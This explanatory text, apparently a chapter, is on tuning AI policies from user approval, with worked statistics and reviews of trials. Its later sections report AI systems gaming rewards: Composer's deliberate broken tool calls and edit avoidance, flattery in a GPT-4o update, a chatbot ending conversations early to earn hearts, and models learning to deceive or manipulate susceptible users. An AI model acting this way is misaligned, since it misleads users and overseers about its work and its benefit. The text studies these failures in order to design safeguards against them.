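Shrinkage moves an estimate from what the new data suggest towards what the team believed beforehand. Suppose people approve of 70% of the hand-set rule's decisions, and a new cut-off gets 9 approvals out of 10. The team can treat its earlier belief as 20 extra ratings of the new cut-off, 14 of them approvals:

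(14 + 9) / (20 + 10) = 23 / 30 ≈ 77%

The team should therefore expect about 77% approval, not 90%. In general, if the earlier belief is worth n₀ ratings at a rate of m, and the new cut-off gets k approvals out of n, then

estimate = (n₀m + k) / (n₀ + n)

The earlier belief counts for less as ratings accumulate. With 90 approvals out of 100, the estimate is 87%.

The team's belief counts as 20 ratings if the team expects the true approval rates of plausible cut-offs to vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the team expects a standard deviation of only 5 points, the belief counts as about 83 ratings, and 9 approvals out of 10 raise the estimate only to 72%.

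Shrinkage changes which cut-off looks best only if some have more ratings than others. A cut-off with 85 approvals out of 100 has a lower raw score than one with 9 out of 10, but its shrunken estimate is higher, at 83% against 77%. If every cut-off has 20 ratings, the same one wins with or without shrinkage, but the team expects a lower approval rate from it. Shrinkage also makes a real improvement take longer to show up, especially if the 70% that estimates are pulled toward came from users unlike the current ones.

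#### Penalising distance from the old rule

The program can apply the same idea to the cut-off itself. It chooses the c that maximises

(total estimated reward) − λ(c − c₀)²

where c₀ is the hand-set value and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Near its peak, the total reward is roughly a parabola whose steepness grows with the number of responses. The best c is then a weighted average of c₀ and the value that the responses favour. Suppose c₀ is 0.5, the responses alone favour 0.3, and the penalty is as strong as 100 responses. The program chooses 0.43 after 50 responses and 0.33 after 500.

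For a rule with many weights, penalising changes in behaviour often makes more sense than penalising changes in the weights. A common measure of change in behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the new and old rules give every action the same probability. When c drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the divergence is 0.067 for a suggestion with confidence 0.60 but only 0.003 for one with confidence 0.95, because the assistant was already almost certain to show the second suggestion.

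#### Capping the change

A simpler method is to cap how far c can move in each update. The team might set the cap at 0.02, but ten unlucky updates in the same direction could still move c by 0.2, so the team also needs to limit c's total distance from its hand-set value.

In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) tested a total limit using a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had learned to walk to a goal without collisions, but rotating its distance sensor by 15 degrees cut its success rate from 93% to 72%. They then trained a model on 500 corrections to the robot's direction of movement and let the model change each direction by at most 60 degrees, which raised the success rate to 82%.

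The limit was less helpful when the robot moved to a very different building, where the original policy succeeded 68% of the time. With the 60-degree limit, the learned corrections gave 65%. With a 180-degree limit, which allows any direction, success fell to 61% and collisions rose from 4% to 21%. A route-planning program that supplied the right corrections reached 93% without the 60-degree limit and only 73% with it. So a limit protects the original policy from poor corrections, but it also prevents a large change when one is needed.

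### Sharing responses between people

A team can tune one rule on everybody's responses or a separate rule for each person. Tuning a shared rule is faster but ignores differences in taste, while tuning separate rules is slow but fits each person. Partial pooling is a compromise that shrinks each person's estimate towards the group's average.

Suppose programmers on average accept 40% of suggestions with confidence 0.60, and one programmer has accepted 2 out of 10. How far the program should believe those ten responses depends on how much programmers differ:

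| Standard deviation between programmers | Group average is worth | Estimate for this programmer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 95 responses | 38% |
| 10 points | 23 responses | 34% |
| 20 points | 5 responses | 27% |

All three estimates are above the break-even rate of 25%, so the assistant keeps showing these suggestions. If the programmer goes on to accept only 20 out of 100, the estimate in the middle row drops to 24%, and the assistant should stop.

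The program can learn the spread from the data. Tomkins, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *IntelligentPooling*, describe a method that gives each person i the weights

wᵢ = w + uᵢ

where w is common to everyone and uᵢ is that person's deviation. At each update, the program chooses the size of the deviations that makes all the responses so far most probable. If people respond alike, the deviations shrink towards zero and everyone shares one rule. If people differ a lot, each person's own responses count for more.

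They tested it on simulated users modelled on an earlier trial of walking suggestions, with 32 users per trial and ten weeks per user. In one test, half the users benefited from a suggestion in 75% of situations and the other half in 25%. A fully shared rule treated the two groups almost alike, sending suggestions 49% of the time to the first and 46% to the second. Separate rules sent them 65% and 49% of the time, and partial pooling 59% and 36%. A rival method did about as well as partial pooling (57% and 35%), but it needed an approximate map of which users were alike. Tomkins and colleagues report 26% lower regret than existing methods overall, although the fully shared rule did very well when all the users were the same.

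### Trials in mobile health

Health researchers have tuned small policies in trials with real users. The reward is what people do after a message, such as walking or brushing their teeth, rather than whether they approve of it. But the learning problem is much the same, because the program chooses whether to interrupt someone and gets only a few noisy responses from each person.

HeartSteps, the walking trial from the previous section, tuned a separate rule for each person, using up to 450 decisions over the 90 days that Ghosh and colleagues analysed. Because data was limited, the designers started every rule from estimates based on a pilot study. The part of the model that predicted a suggestion's benefit had only five weights, including one for location and one for how many messages the person had recently received. For the first week, the program sent suggestions with a fixed probability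 of 25% while it collected data. After that, it kept the probability between 20% and 80%, so that a run of unlucky results could not stop the suggestions altogether.

The program updated the rule every night. According to *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the trial's protocol, the program sends suggestions more often in situations where the person has responded to them and less often where the person has not. If someone tires of the suggestions, the program sends fewer to give them a break.

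Oralytics, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024, took the opposite approach by pooling all participants' data. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an app that decided twice a day for 70 days whether to send a prompt about toothbrushing. The trial enrolled 79 people, 72 of whom had usable data. That gave 140 decisions per person and about 10,000 in all. The algorithm used this data to make weekly updates to a single model, which had five weights for the benefit of a prompt.

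Trella and colleagues later simulated the trial 500 times with and without pooling. Average brushing quality, measured in seconds, was 69.7 with pooling and 69.4 without. For people at the 25th percentile, it was 43.0 either way. They conclude that pooling was worthwhile. The difference in the averages is too large to be simulation noise, but a gain of about 0.3 seconds is very small.

They also used Ghosh and colleagues' resampling method to check whether the program had learned anything. It had learned that prompts helped in the evening for people who had brushed poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It had also learned that prompts didn't help in the morning for people who already brushed well, had received more prompts and had used the app. In a third situation, a morning after poor brushing, the predicted benefit rose steadily during the trial, but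 simulations with no real benefit produced the same pattern. So 10,000 decisions were enough to learn only part of what a five-weight rule could express.

A much larger trial better shows how much such tuning can achieve. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to four groups for 60 days. One group received no extra messages, and the other three received one a day. The program chose the message's theme and time at random for one group, by a fixed rule based on an initial survey for another, and by a learned policy for the last. The learned policy used a model, retrained every week on everyone's data, that predicted the change in steps for each of 12 combinations of theme and time.

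In the first month, people with the learned policy walked 296 more steps a day than those without messages, 218 more than those with random messages and 238 more than those with the fixed rule. In the second month, they walked 210 more steps a day than those without messages, and the differences from the other two groups were no longer statistically significant. The analysis covered only the 7,711 people who met the entry criteria and had enough step data in every month, so the results may not apply to people who lost interest. The fixed rule did no better than random choice, which suggests that basing a hand-set rule on theory doesn't guarantee that it works well.

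Participants also gave 92,945 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The model used each person's recent ratings as an input, but its most important inputs were the person's usual step count, weight and age.

### Predicting approval instead of following its gradient

Lee and colleagues' program predicted the reward for each action and usually took the action with the highest prediction. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the method compared with COACH earlier, does this with human feedback. Knox and Stone introduced it in 2009. Its model Ĥ(s, a) predicts the feedback H for action a in situation s, and training minimises the sum of squared errors

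Σ (Ĥ(s, a) − H(s, a))²

In the coding assistant, taking the action with the highest Ĥ means showing a suggestion whenever its estimated acceptance rate is above 25%.

Prediction learns more from few responses than policy gradient does, because the program can refit its model to every response it has collected, without importance weights, as long as people's reactions to a given suggestion haven't changed. Prediction also has no learning rate that could move the cut-off too far after one response.

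TAMER also avoids the praise loops described earlier, because it doesn't add up future feedback. At each step it takes the action that people rated highest in that situation, so the chance of more praise for returning to an earlier tile doesn't affect its choice. Zhang and colleagues report that a 2018 version using neural networks learned to play an Atari bowling game better than the people who trained it.

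But TAMER treats feedback as a fixed score for each action, and people often give less praise once the learner has improved. In the trials with the wheeled robot, MacGlashan and colleagues found that TAMER learned three simple behaviours but failed on two that the trainer built up in stages. In one, the robot had to go back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, but after the trainer taught it what to do at the cylinder, it forgot part of what it had learned about the ball.

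The robot in the earlier example moved off after it was praised for staying still. Suppose the first burst of praise is worth 10, and the model predicts a reward of 6 for moving forward. A later single reward of 1 lowers the average for staying still to 5.5, so moving forward now has the higher predicted reward. An assistant that learns from the Tab key is less prone to this problem because every acceptance counts the same.

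It still gets no responses to the suggestions it hides, so it needs some deliberate exploration, such as Thompson sampling. HeartSteps and Oralytics both used modified forms of Thompson sampling.

### Testing a few settings efficiently

Bayesian optimisation is designed for cases where a team can't predict the response to each decision but can measure how well a whole session went. It fits a curve of average reward against the cut-off, estimates the uncertainty at each point, and uses both to choose the next cut-off to test. The usual model for the curve is a Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby cut-offs earn similar rewards.

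Suppose the team expects an average reward of 0.10 per suggestion at any cut-off, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the rewards of two cut-offs 0.15 apart have a correlation of 0.61. It tests c = 0.50 on 100 suggestions, and the average reward is 0.16. The program then gives each cut-off a score equal to its expected reward plus two standard deviations:

| Cut-off | Expected reward | Standard deviation | Score |
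|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.138 | 0.030 | 0.198 |
| 0.33 | 0.120 | 0.045 | 0.211 |
| 0.20 | 0.105 | 0.050 | 0.205 |

The estimate for 0.50 is below the 0.16 the team observed because the model includes shrinkage. The test also raised the estimate for 0.33, which nobody has tried. The next test should be at 0.33, or at 0.67, which has the same score by symmetry. Both are close enough to 0.50 to share some of its good result, but far enough away that their own results are uncertain.

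The method suits rules with only a few settings. With five values per setting, two settings have 25 combinations, but 12 settings have about 244 million, and a handful of tests provides little information about most of those. The method also doesn't remove the noise in people's responses, so distinguishing 0.40 from 0.50 still takes thousands of suggestions.

Researchers can fit the same kind of curve to comparisons, in which people say which of two behaviours they prefer. Zhang and colleagues describe a method that does this and then picks the question whose answer would rule out the most remaining possibilities.

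### Choosing which decisions to have rated

When ratings are expensive, some are worth more than others. In the example with four levels of confidence, the number of responses needed to place an acceptance rate two standard errors from the break-even rate differs greatly between levels:

| Confidence | True acceptance rate | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 10% | 16 |
| 0.45 | 20% | 256 |
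| 0.60 | 40% | 43 |
| 0.80 | 60% | 8 |

A team needs about 1,024 responses if it collects equal numbers at every level until all four are clear, but about 323 if it stops asking about each level once that level is clear. It can't know the true rates in advance, but it can check after every batch which levels are still in doubt. It might also stop asking about the suggestions at 0.45 before that level is clear, because a mistake there loses little reward.

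Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, study this choice for tasks in which one decision leads to the next. They start with a log of behaviour without rewards and let the learner see the rewards in only some situations. The learner fills in the missing rewards with zero or the lowest possible value, then learns a policy from the completed log. They compare several ways of choosing the situations, including taking the most frequent, choosing at random, and taking those that lead to situations the learner already estimates to be good.

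No method was best on every task. In a small task on a graph, the best of these methods earned 7.7 out of a possible 8.0 with rewards for only half of the situations. In a task that required moving from one room to another, choosing situations at random earned 0.7 out of 1.0 with half the rewards, while the other methods earned 0.2. The learner had to use the doorway between the rooms, but it rarely appeared in the log, so methods that favoured frequent situations tended to miss it. On a cliff-edge task, random choice was by far the worst, scoring about −1,275 with 30% of the rewards, compared with −93 for choosing the situations that the current policy visits most.

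Chaudhari and colleagues also found that, in hindsight, the most useful rewards were those along the best route, those near it that help the learner recover from a mistake, and those at traps. A learner that treats an unseen penalty as zero has no reason to avoid the trap, which may be why the rewards at traps mattered so early. The equivalent for a coding assistant would be to get ratings early for rare but risky decisions, such as offering to delete a file.

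Adding one situation at a time, and keeping the one that improved the policy most, selected a nearly optimal set. But each comparison requires training a new policy and measuring its true performance. A simulator can measure this easily, whereas measuring it with people would use far more approvals than the method saves. The experiments also used only learners that estimate the value of each action, and Chaudhari and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods to future work.

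### Asking for more than yes or no

A rejection shows that an action was wrong, but not what would have been better. A correction such as "more to the left" also gives a direction. Schiavi and colleagues train a model to predict these corrections, then apply it repeatedly to the learner's proposed action until the predicted change is very small. The model can then correct the learner in new situations without further human feedback.

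In a simulated billiards game, 500 to 1,000 corrections cut the training needed by about a third, and yes-or-no feedback needed five times as many labels for the same gain. On the robot navigation task, 350 to 500 corrections were enough, and yes-or-no feedback needed almost ten times as many. A program gave the feedback in these comparisons, without mistakes or inconsistency. In a final test, the researchers themselves gave 500 corrections in under 40 minutes, and the resulting policy worked on a real robot.

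The gain would probably be smaller for a rule with one cut-off. If a programmer rejects a suggestion, the only possible correction is to show fewer, and the policy-gradient update already moves the cut-off that way. A correction is more useful when the assistant hides too much, because people can't accept or reject suggestions they don't see, but they can ask for more. Copilot's eagerness setting lets users make this correction directly.

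#### Comparisons and grades

Comparisons help when people have different standards. One programmer may approve of 90% of suggestions and another of 50%, yet both may prefer the same one of two. The usual model, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 to train simulated robots and game players, gives the probability that someone prefers behaviour 1 as

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two behaviours. Their learner needed comparisons covering as little as 1% of its actions. It asked about the pairs on which several copies of its reward model disagreed most. The drawback is that people have to look at two behaviours for every answer, which takes longer.

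To use this for the cut-off, a team could replay a recorded session and ask whether the programmer would rather have seen the top two suggestions or the top three. Both options come from the same session, so differences between sessions can't affect the answer.

People can also give grades, such as "very bad", "bad", "good" and "very good". *RbRL2.0* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) learns a reward model from the grades and adds a penalty to the policy-gradient update for behaving like examples below the top grade. The penalty is strongest for the worst grade. The paper reports better results than with the reward model alone in a few simulated tasks. This penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to push the policy away from bad examples, instead of holding it near a good one as the penalty described earlier does.

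#### Written comments

A written comment can give the reason for a rejection. Suppose programmers accept 40% of suggestions in ordinary code but only 10% while they are writing documentation. A standard test needs about 29 responses in each setting to detect that difference reliably. If one suggestion in 20 appears in documentation, the assistant has to show about 580 suggestions to collect 29 there, and somebody has to think of checking documentation. A single comment such as "stop interrupting me when I'm writing docs" identifies the problem directly.

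However, the comment is one person's opinion, and the rule may have no setting for it. A developer would have to add a feature for documentation and then check it against other people's responses. Comments are therefore best for deciding what to test, and the developer still needs the 58 responses to find out whether the change helps most people.

### What to do with 50, 500 or 50,000 approvals

With about 50 responses, a team should normally keep its hand-set cut-off and look for large mistakes. If it spreads 52 responses evenly over the four confidence levels, there is a 17% chance that the acceptance rate at 0.60 will wrongly look too low to justify showing those suggestions, and a 25% chance that the rate at 0.45 will wrongly look high enough. Using 50 responses only for these two levels, which lie on either side of the cut-off, reduces those chances to 7% and 22%. The team should also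 shrink its estimates towards what it believed before and compare at most two or three cut-offs. It should ask people directly whether they want more suggestions or fewer, because five thoughtful comments may be more useful than another 50 ratings.

With about 500 responses, predicting acceptance works well for a short rule. At 125 responses per level, the assistant would almost never wrongly hide the suggestions at 0.60, and it would wrongly show those at 0.45 about 7% of the time. The team can fit one acceptance curve to everyone's responses, with an adjustment for each person that is shrunk toward zero, and set the cut-off where the curve crosses 25%. After each batch, it should refit the curve to all the data, limit how far the cut-off can move, and keep showing a few suggestions from just below it. Policy gradient is a poor choice here because one reliable estimate of the gradient takes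 about 1,300 responses in the four-level example.

With 50,000 responses, the team could make nearly 40 such estimates, which makes policy gradient practical. But it should first check how many people the responses came from. If responses from the same person have the correlation of 0.1 used earlier, 1,000 responses from each of 50 people provide about as much information as 500 independent responses. Recruiting new participants would then improve a rule meant for new users more than collecting further responses from the same 50 people.

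A team tuning a single show-or-hide cut-off has little reason to switch from prediction to policy gradient, even with plenty of independent data. Lee and colleagues still used prediction to choose among 12 actions, although they had about 120,000 daily decisions from the people they analysed in the learned-policy group. Policy gradient makes more sense when the rule has many weights, when one decision changes the situations that follow, or when the team can't build a model that predicts responses well. In those cases, the team can start from the rule it tuned by prediction, penalise distance from that rule, and collect at least 1,300 fresh responses for each update.

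## When approval and benefit come apart

The advice in the previous section assumes that people approve of what is good for them. More responses correct an overfitted rule, but if people approve of something useless, more responses can make the rule worse while its approval on new cases stays high.

### Short suggestions that save no time

Suppose the coding assistant produces two kinds of suggestion equally often. Short ones complete something obvious, such as a closing bracket and a semicolon, and long ones contain a ten-line function. Mozannar and colleagues define a suggestion's value as the time it saves. If the suggestion appears instantly, and a programmer who rejects it then writes the code at the usual speed, their formula becomes

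time saved = p(W − E) − V

Showing a code suggestion saves time if p is above V / (W − E), where p is the probability that the suggestion is accepted, V is the time spent reading it, W is the time needed to write the code by hand, and E is the time spent editing the suggestion if it is accepted.

| Suggestion | Accepted | W | E | V | Average time saved | Break-even acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
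| Short | 80% | 0.5 s | 0 s | 0.4 s | 0 s | 80% |
| Long | 30% | 60 s | 20 s | 8 s | 4 s | 20% |

Suppose the designer sets a target of 40%, so an acceptance earns 0.6 and a rejection −0.4. Short suggestions then earn 0.40 on average and long ones −0.10. If the rule has a setting for maximum length, the program learns to show only the short ones. The acceptance rate rises from 55% to 80%, while the average time saved falls from 2 seconds per suggestion to zero.

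With ten responses to long suggestions, there is a 35% chance that programmers accept at least four, in which case the program keeps showing long suggestions by luck. With 100 responses, the chance that they accept at least 40 is about 2%. More feedback therefore makes the program more likely to stop showing long suggestions, which is the harmful change.

A target of 25% would keep the long suggestions in this example, but no single target is right for both kinds of suggestion, since their break-even rates are 20% and 80%. If the assistant must choose between offering a whole function and offering only its first line, it will offer whichever has the higher acceptance rate, regardless of the target.

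Mozannar and colleagues tested this kind of choice on 164 short Python problems. They cut each correct solution off after every token, which gave candidates ranging from a single token to the complete solution. They then used a model trained on Copilot's logs to pick the candidate that programmers seemed most likely to accept. When the model's input was only the written description of the problem, the lengths of its picks were spread almost evenly. When the input also included the first one to three lines of the solution, the pick came from the shortest fifth of the candidates for over 60 problems, about twice as many as an even spread would give. For at least 40 problems, the pick was a single token.

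The model had learned only from suggestions that Copilot chose to show, which may already have been short, and no programmers used its picks. But GitHub reached a similar conclusion about its own product. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the original Copilot aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, but the company realised this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It also began to count the characters that programmers accepted and kept. An early version trained by reinforcement learning then produced long suggestions padded with comments, so GitHub penalised unnecessary comments. The released model raised accepted-and-kept characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%, though neither figure measures time saved.

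### Composer's two exploits

Cursor's experience with Composer shows how a reward can go wrong even when it comes from people doing real work. Jackson and colleagues described its five-hour training loop in March 2026. Besides the small rise in surviving edits and small drop in dissatisfied messages described earlier, Composer 1.5's responses arrived 10.3% faster. A surviving edit is better evidence of benefit than a button click, but Cursor gives no margins of error for these gains.

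Training also produced two behaviours that raised the reward without helping users. The first was the broken tool calls described earlier, which Composer made on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer could learn this from the policy-gradient update even though Cursor discarded those examples. Suppose a genuine attempt has a 10% chance of success, and the rewards are 0.75 for success and −0.25 for failure, as in the running example. The average reward for a genuine attempt is then −0.15, so the update makes genuine attempts less likely. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, broken calls become more likely. Once Cursor counted broken calls as failures, each would earn −0.25 in this example, which is worse than the average for a genuine attempt.

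The second behaviour was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so the model could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, nothing pushed the model back towards editing. The share of responses containing edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it, but hasn't published the new formula.

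#### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real use makes such exploits more likely but also harder to get away with. Exploits are more likely because every part of the system that collects responses and converts them into rewards is a possible weak point. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users have work to finish and complain when it goes badly, so each exploit helps reveal a flaw in the system. Training on real use also avoids the errors that come from simulating users, whom they consider the hardest part of a coding environment to imitate.

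The argument works only if users' complaints reach the reward or someone at the company. Users who received broken tool calls may well have been annoyed, but Cursor discarded those examples. Composer's editing rate fell while the reward still favoured clarifying questions, and Cursor's staff had to notice the drop. Jackson and colleagues themselves say that a higher reward means a better model only if the reward captures what users want.

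Real approval can also teach a model a bad habit directly, as it did with Meta's chatbot. In the live test described earlier, the version trained hardest to earn hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness, as scored by a model trained on expert judgements, fell by 16%. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who hadn't finished. Han and colleagues traced this to the training data, in which messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The model learned to end conversations because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant one.

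Cursor may not have kept the five-hour loop for later models. In the forum thread *Extreme fluctuations in Composer 2 performance* (2026), someone who appears to be on Cursor's staff wrote that Composer 2 has a static checkpoint and that the company does not retrain it every five hours.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

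OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the new version's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release checks included no specific test for flattery. The company trusted the users' response over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

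Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add details from interviews with employees. Users in the live comparison preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone had warned that it was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the problem to the weight given to exchanges that users liked, a firmer diagnosis than OpenAI's, which cited several interacting changes. They also report that OpenAI's chief executive later described the last couple of updates as too flattering, including the one the company had gone back to.

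A larger live comparison would probably not have helped, because it would only have measured the same preference more precisely. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

### People's ratings of flattering answers

Experiments published since then confirm that people tend to rate flattery highly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or challenged it. Those it endorsed became 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments,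 which used imagined conflicts.

Across the three experiments, people rated the endorsing answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they were also about 13% more likely to say they would return to the same chatbot. So a program that learned from either measure would favour the answers that made people less willing to apologise. The experiments measured intentions rather than later behaviour. They also compared endorsement with disapproval, without a neutral answer, so people may have been marking down criticism as much as rewarding flattery.

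Ratings from ordinary use show a broadly similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) classified more than 500,000 user-rated Claude conversations by their risk of distorting users' beliefs, moral judgements or actions, for instance when Claude writes a user's personal messages word for word. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

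When the transcript showed that the user's judgements or actions had actually been distorted, approval was well below average, often because the user expressed regret. But when users had adopted false beliefs, approval stayed above average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. The data cannot show how the same users would have rated a better answer.

### Singling out susceptible users

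A policy that can tell users apart may learn to mislead only those who reward it for doing so. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a small group rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in.

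Even when susceptible users made up 2% of all users, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from clues in the conversation. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model, since few test questions resemble a conversation with a susceptible user.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. In another setting, the chatbot learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but began to talk users out of making the booking.

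Language models played all the users, and the researchers instructed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiments therefore show what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are. For ethical reasons, a company could not easily repeat the experiments with real people.

### What a short rule can exploit

These experiments used large language models, which can produce almost any text. Tuning a rule with two or three settings leaves far fewer ways to raise approval without helping people. Changing a single confidence cut-off only raises or lowers the number of suggestions shown, so it cannot introduce flattery, lies about a booking or needless comments. A team can also try the cut-off's whole range before tuning starts and see what the worst value would do.

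But the risk depends more on what the rule can observe and which actions it can choose than on how many settings it has. In the earlier example, a single setting, the maximum length, is enough to remove every useful suggestion. A short rule that chooses among a language model's outputs can also favour flattering or padded ones, even though it can't write them.

One extra input may be enough for a simple rule to single people out. Suppose 2% of programmers accept 90% of a certain kind of poor suggestion without reading it, while everyone else accepts 10%. The overall acceptance rate is 11.6%, below the 25% target, so a rule that treats everyone alike learns to hide these suggestions. Now suppose the rule also takes into account whether the programmer accepted the last two suggestions of this kind. Among programmers who did, 62% belong to the first group, and the chance that the next suggestion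 is accepted is about 60%. Because this is above the target, the rule learns to keep showing poor suggestions to people who don't check them.

Copilot's old filter used the response to the previous suggestion as an input, so this kind of rule is realistic. There is also an innocent reason to use such an input, because programmers who accept many suggestions may find them helpful. The acceptance data can't show whether they do. However, anyone who reads a short rule can see the weight on past acceptances and check the code those programmers accepted. This is much harder when the behaviour is hidden among a neural network's billions of weights.

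### Ratings after the outcome

One remedy is to ask people for their rating after they have seen the result. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that an immediate rating depends on what a person expects to happen, and that a chatbot can raise those expectations without improving the outcome. If the person rates the outcome instead, overselling no longer raises the rating.

In one study, researchers trained two versions of a shopping chatbot, one on immediate ratings and one on ratings given after the buyer, played by a language model, had learned more about the product. They then tested both chatbots with 200 people, who had to find a product that met a given requirement, such as a certain screen resolution. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after those who bought had learned whether the product met the requirement.

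| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility was −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a product that met the requirement, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a team that collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. However, the purchases were imaginary, and each had a clear result that participants learned straight away.

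A coding assistant can often observe real outcomes instead of simulating them. It could wait a day, check whether the programmer had kept the accepted code, and then assign the reward. But by then the rule may have changed, so the program would need importance weights to correct for the difference, and other edits may have affected the outcome. Later ratings also don't reflect harm that people never discover, as with the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs.

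Larger tasks may make delayed feedback more natural. Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to work for hours between messages from the user. Users will then give feedback less often, but each time they will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

### Measuring benefit directly

If the designer can estimate the times in the earlier formula, the reward can be the time saved. For the long suggestion, an acceptance would earn 60 − 20 − 8 = 32 and a rejection would earn −8, for an average of 4. The short suggestion would earn 0.1 when accepted and −0.4 when rejected, for an average of 0. This reward would favor keeping the long suggestion, even though programmers reject it 70% of the time.

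These times are hard to estimate. When Mozannar and colleagues tried to predict how long a programmer would spend checking a suggestion, their best model explained only 13% of the variation. The formula also leaves out anything useful that programmers may learn from a suggestion they reject. A designer can use simpler measures, but each creates its own incentive. Rewarding the amount of code kept, for example, favours long-winded code.

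Long-term measures can also fail to measure benefit. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to remain active the following week. But the GPT-4o version that OpenAI withdrew also brought people back more often, and people in experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more willing to return to the chatbot that flattered them. Returning shows that people want the product, but they may want it for a bad reason.

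Combining approval with other goals can weaken its tendency to favor disempowering answers without reversing it. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They used it to choose the best of up to 32 responses to prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, which barely changed the share of such answers.

It therefore helps to keep at least one measure out of the reward and watch it for unexpected changes. For the coding assistant, the team could track the average length of accepted suggestions and, on a small sample of tasks, the time programmers take with and without the assistant. If acceptance rises while accepted suggestions get shorter and tasks take just as long, the team should suspect that the reward favors suggestions that win approval without helping programmers.

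### Limits that approval cannot move

A designer can also decide some behaviour in advance, regardless of what people approve of. Han and colleagues trained their chatbot on a weighted mix of goals, in which more hearts can make up for less helpfulness. Reducing the weight on hearts from 0.3 to 0.1 cut the loss in the helpfulness score from 16% to 4%, but also cut the gain in hearts from 28% to 9.7%. For future work, they suggest rewarding the model for hearts only if its response is already helpful enough.

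For the coding assistant, the team could forbid the program from lowering the maximum length below five lines, or from using a programmer's past acceptances as an input. The limit has to address the problem. A cap of ten suggestions an hour would reduce interruptions, but it would worsen the bias towards short suggestions. At a target of 25%, a short suggestion gets an average reward of 0.55 and a long one 0.05, so the program would use up the cap on short ones.

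### Reviewing each change

After withdrawing its April update to GPT-4o, OpenAI said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each release. It also committed to blocking a release over testers' concerns, even if live comparisons looked good. The second commitment matters more, since testers had already raised concerns about the April update.

A short rule is much easier to review. A reviewer who sees that the maximum length has dropped from ten lines to one can ask why before the change reaches anyone. The team can then give the reviewer a sample of suggestions that the old rule would have shown and the new one would hide. Programmers should judge whether those suggestions would have helped, since their acceptance rate is the measure in doubt. Updates also have to be infrequent enough for someone to review each one properly. A new version every five hours would require about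 34 reviews a week, compared with one for a weekly update.
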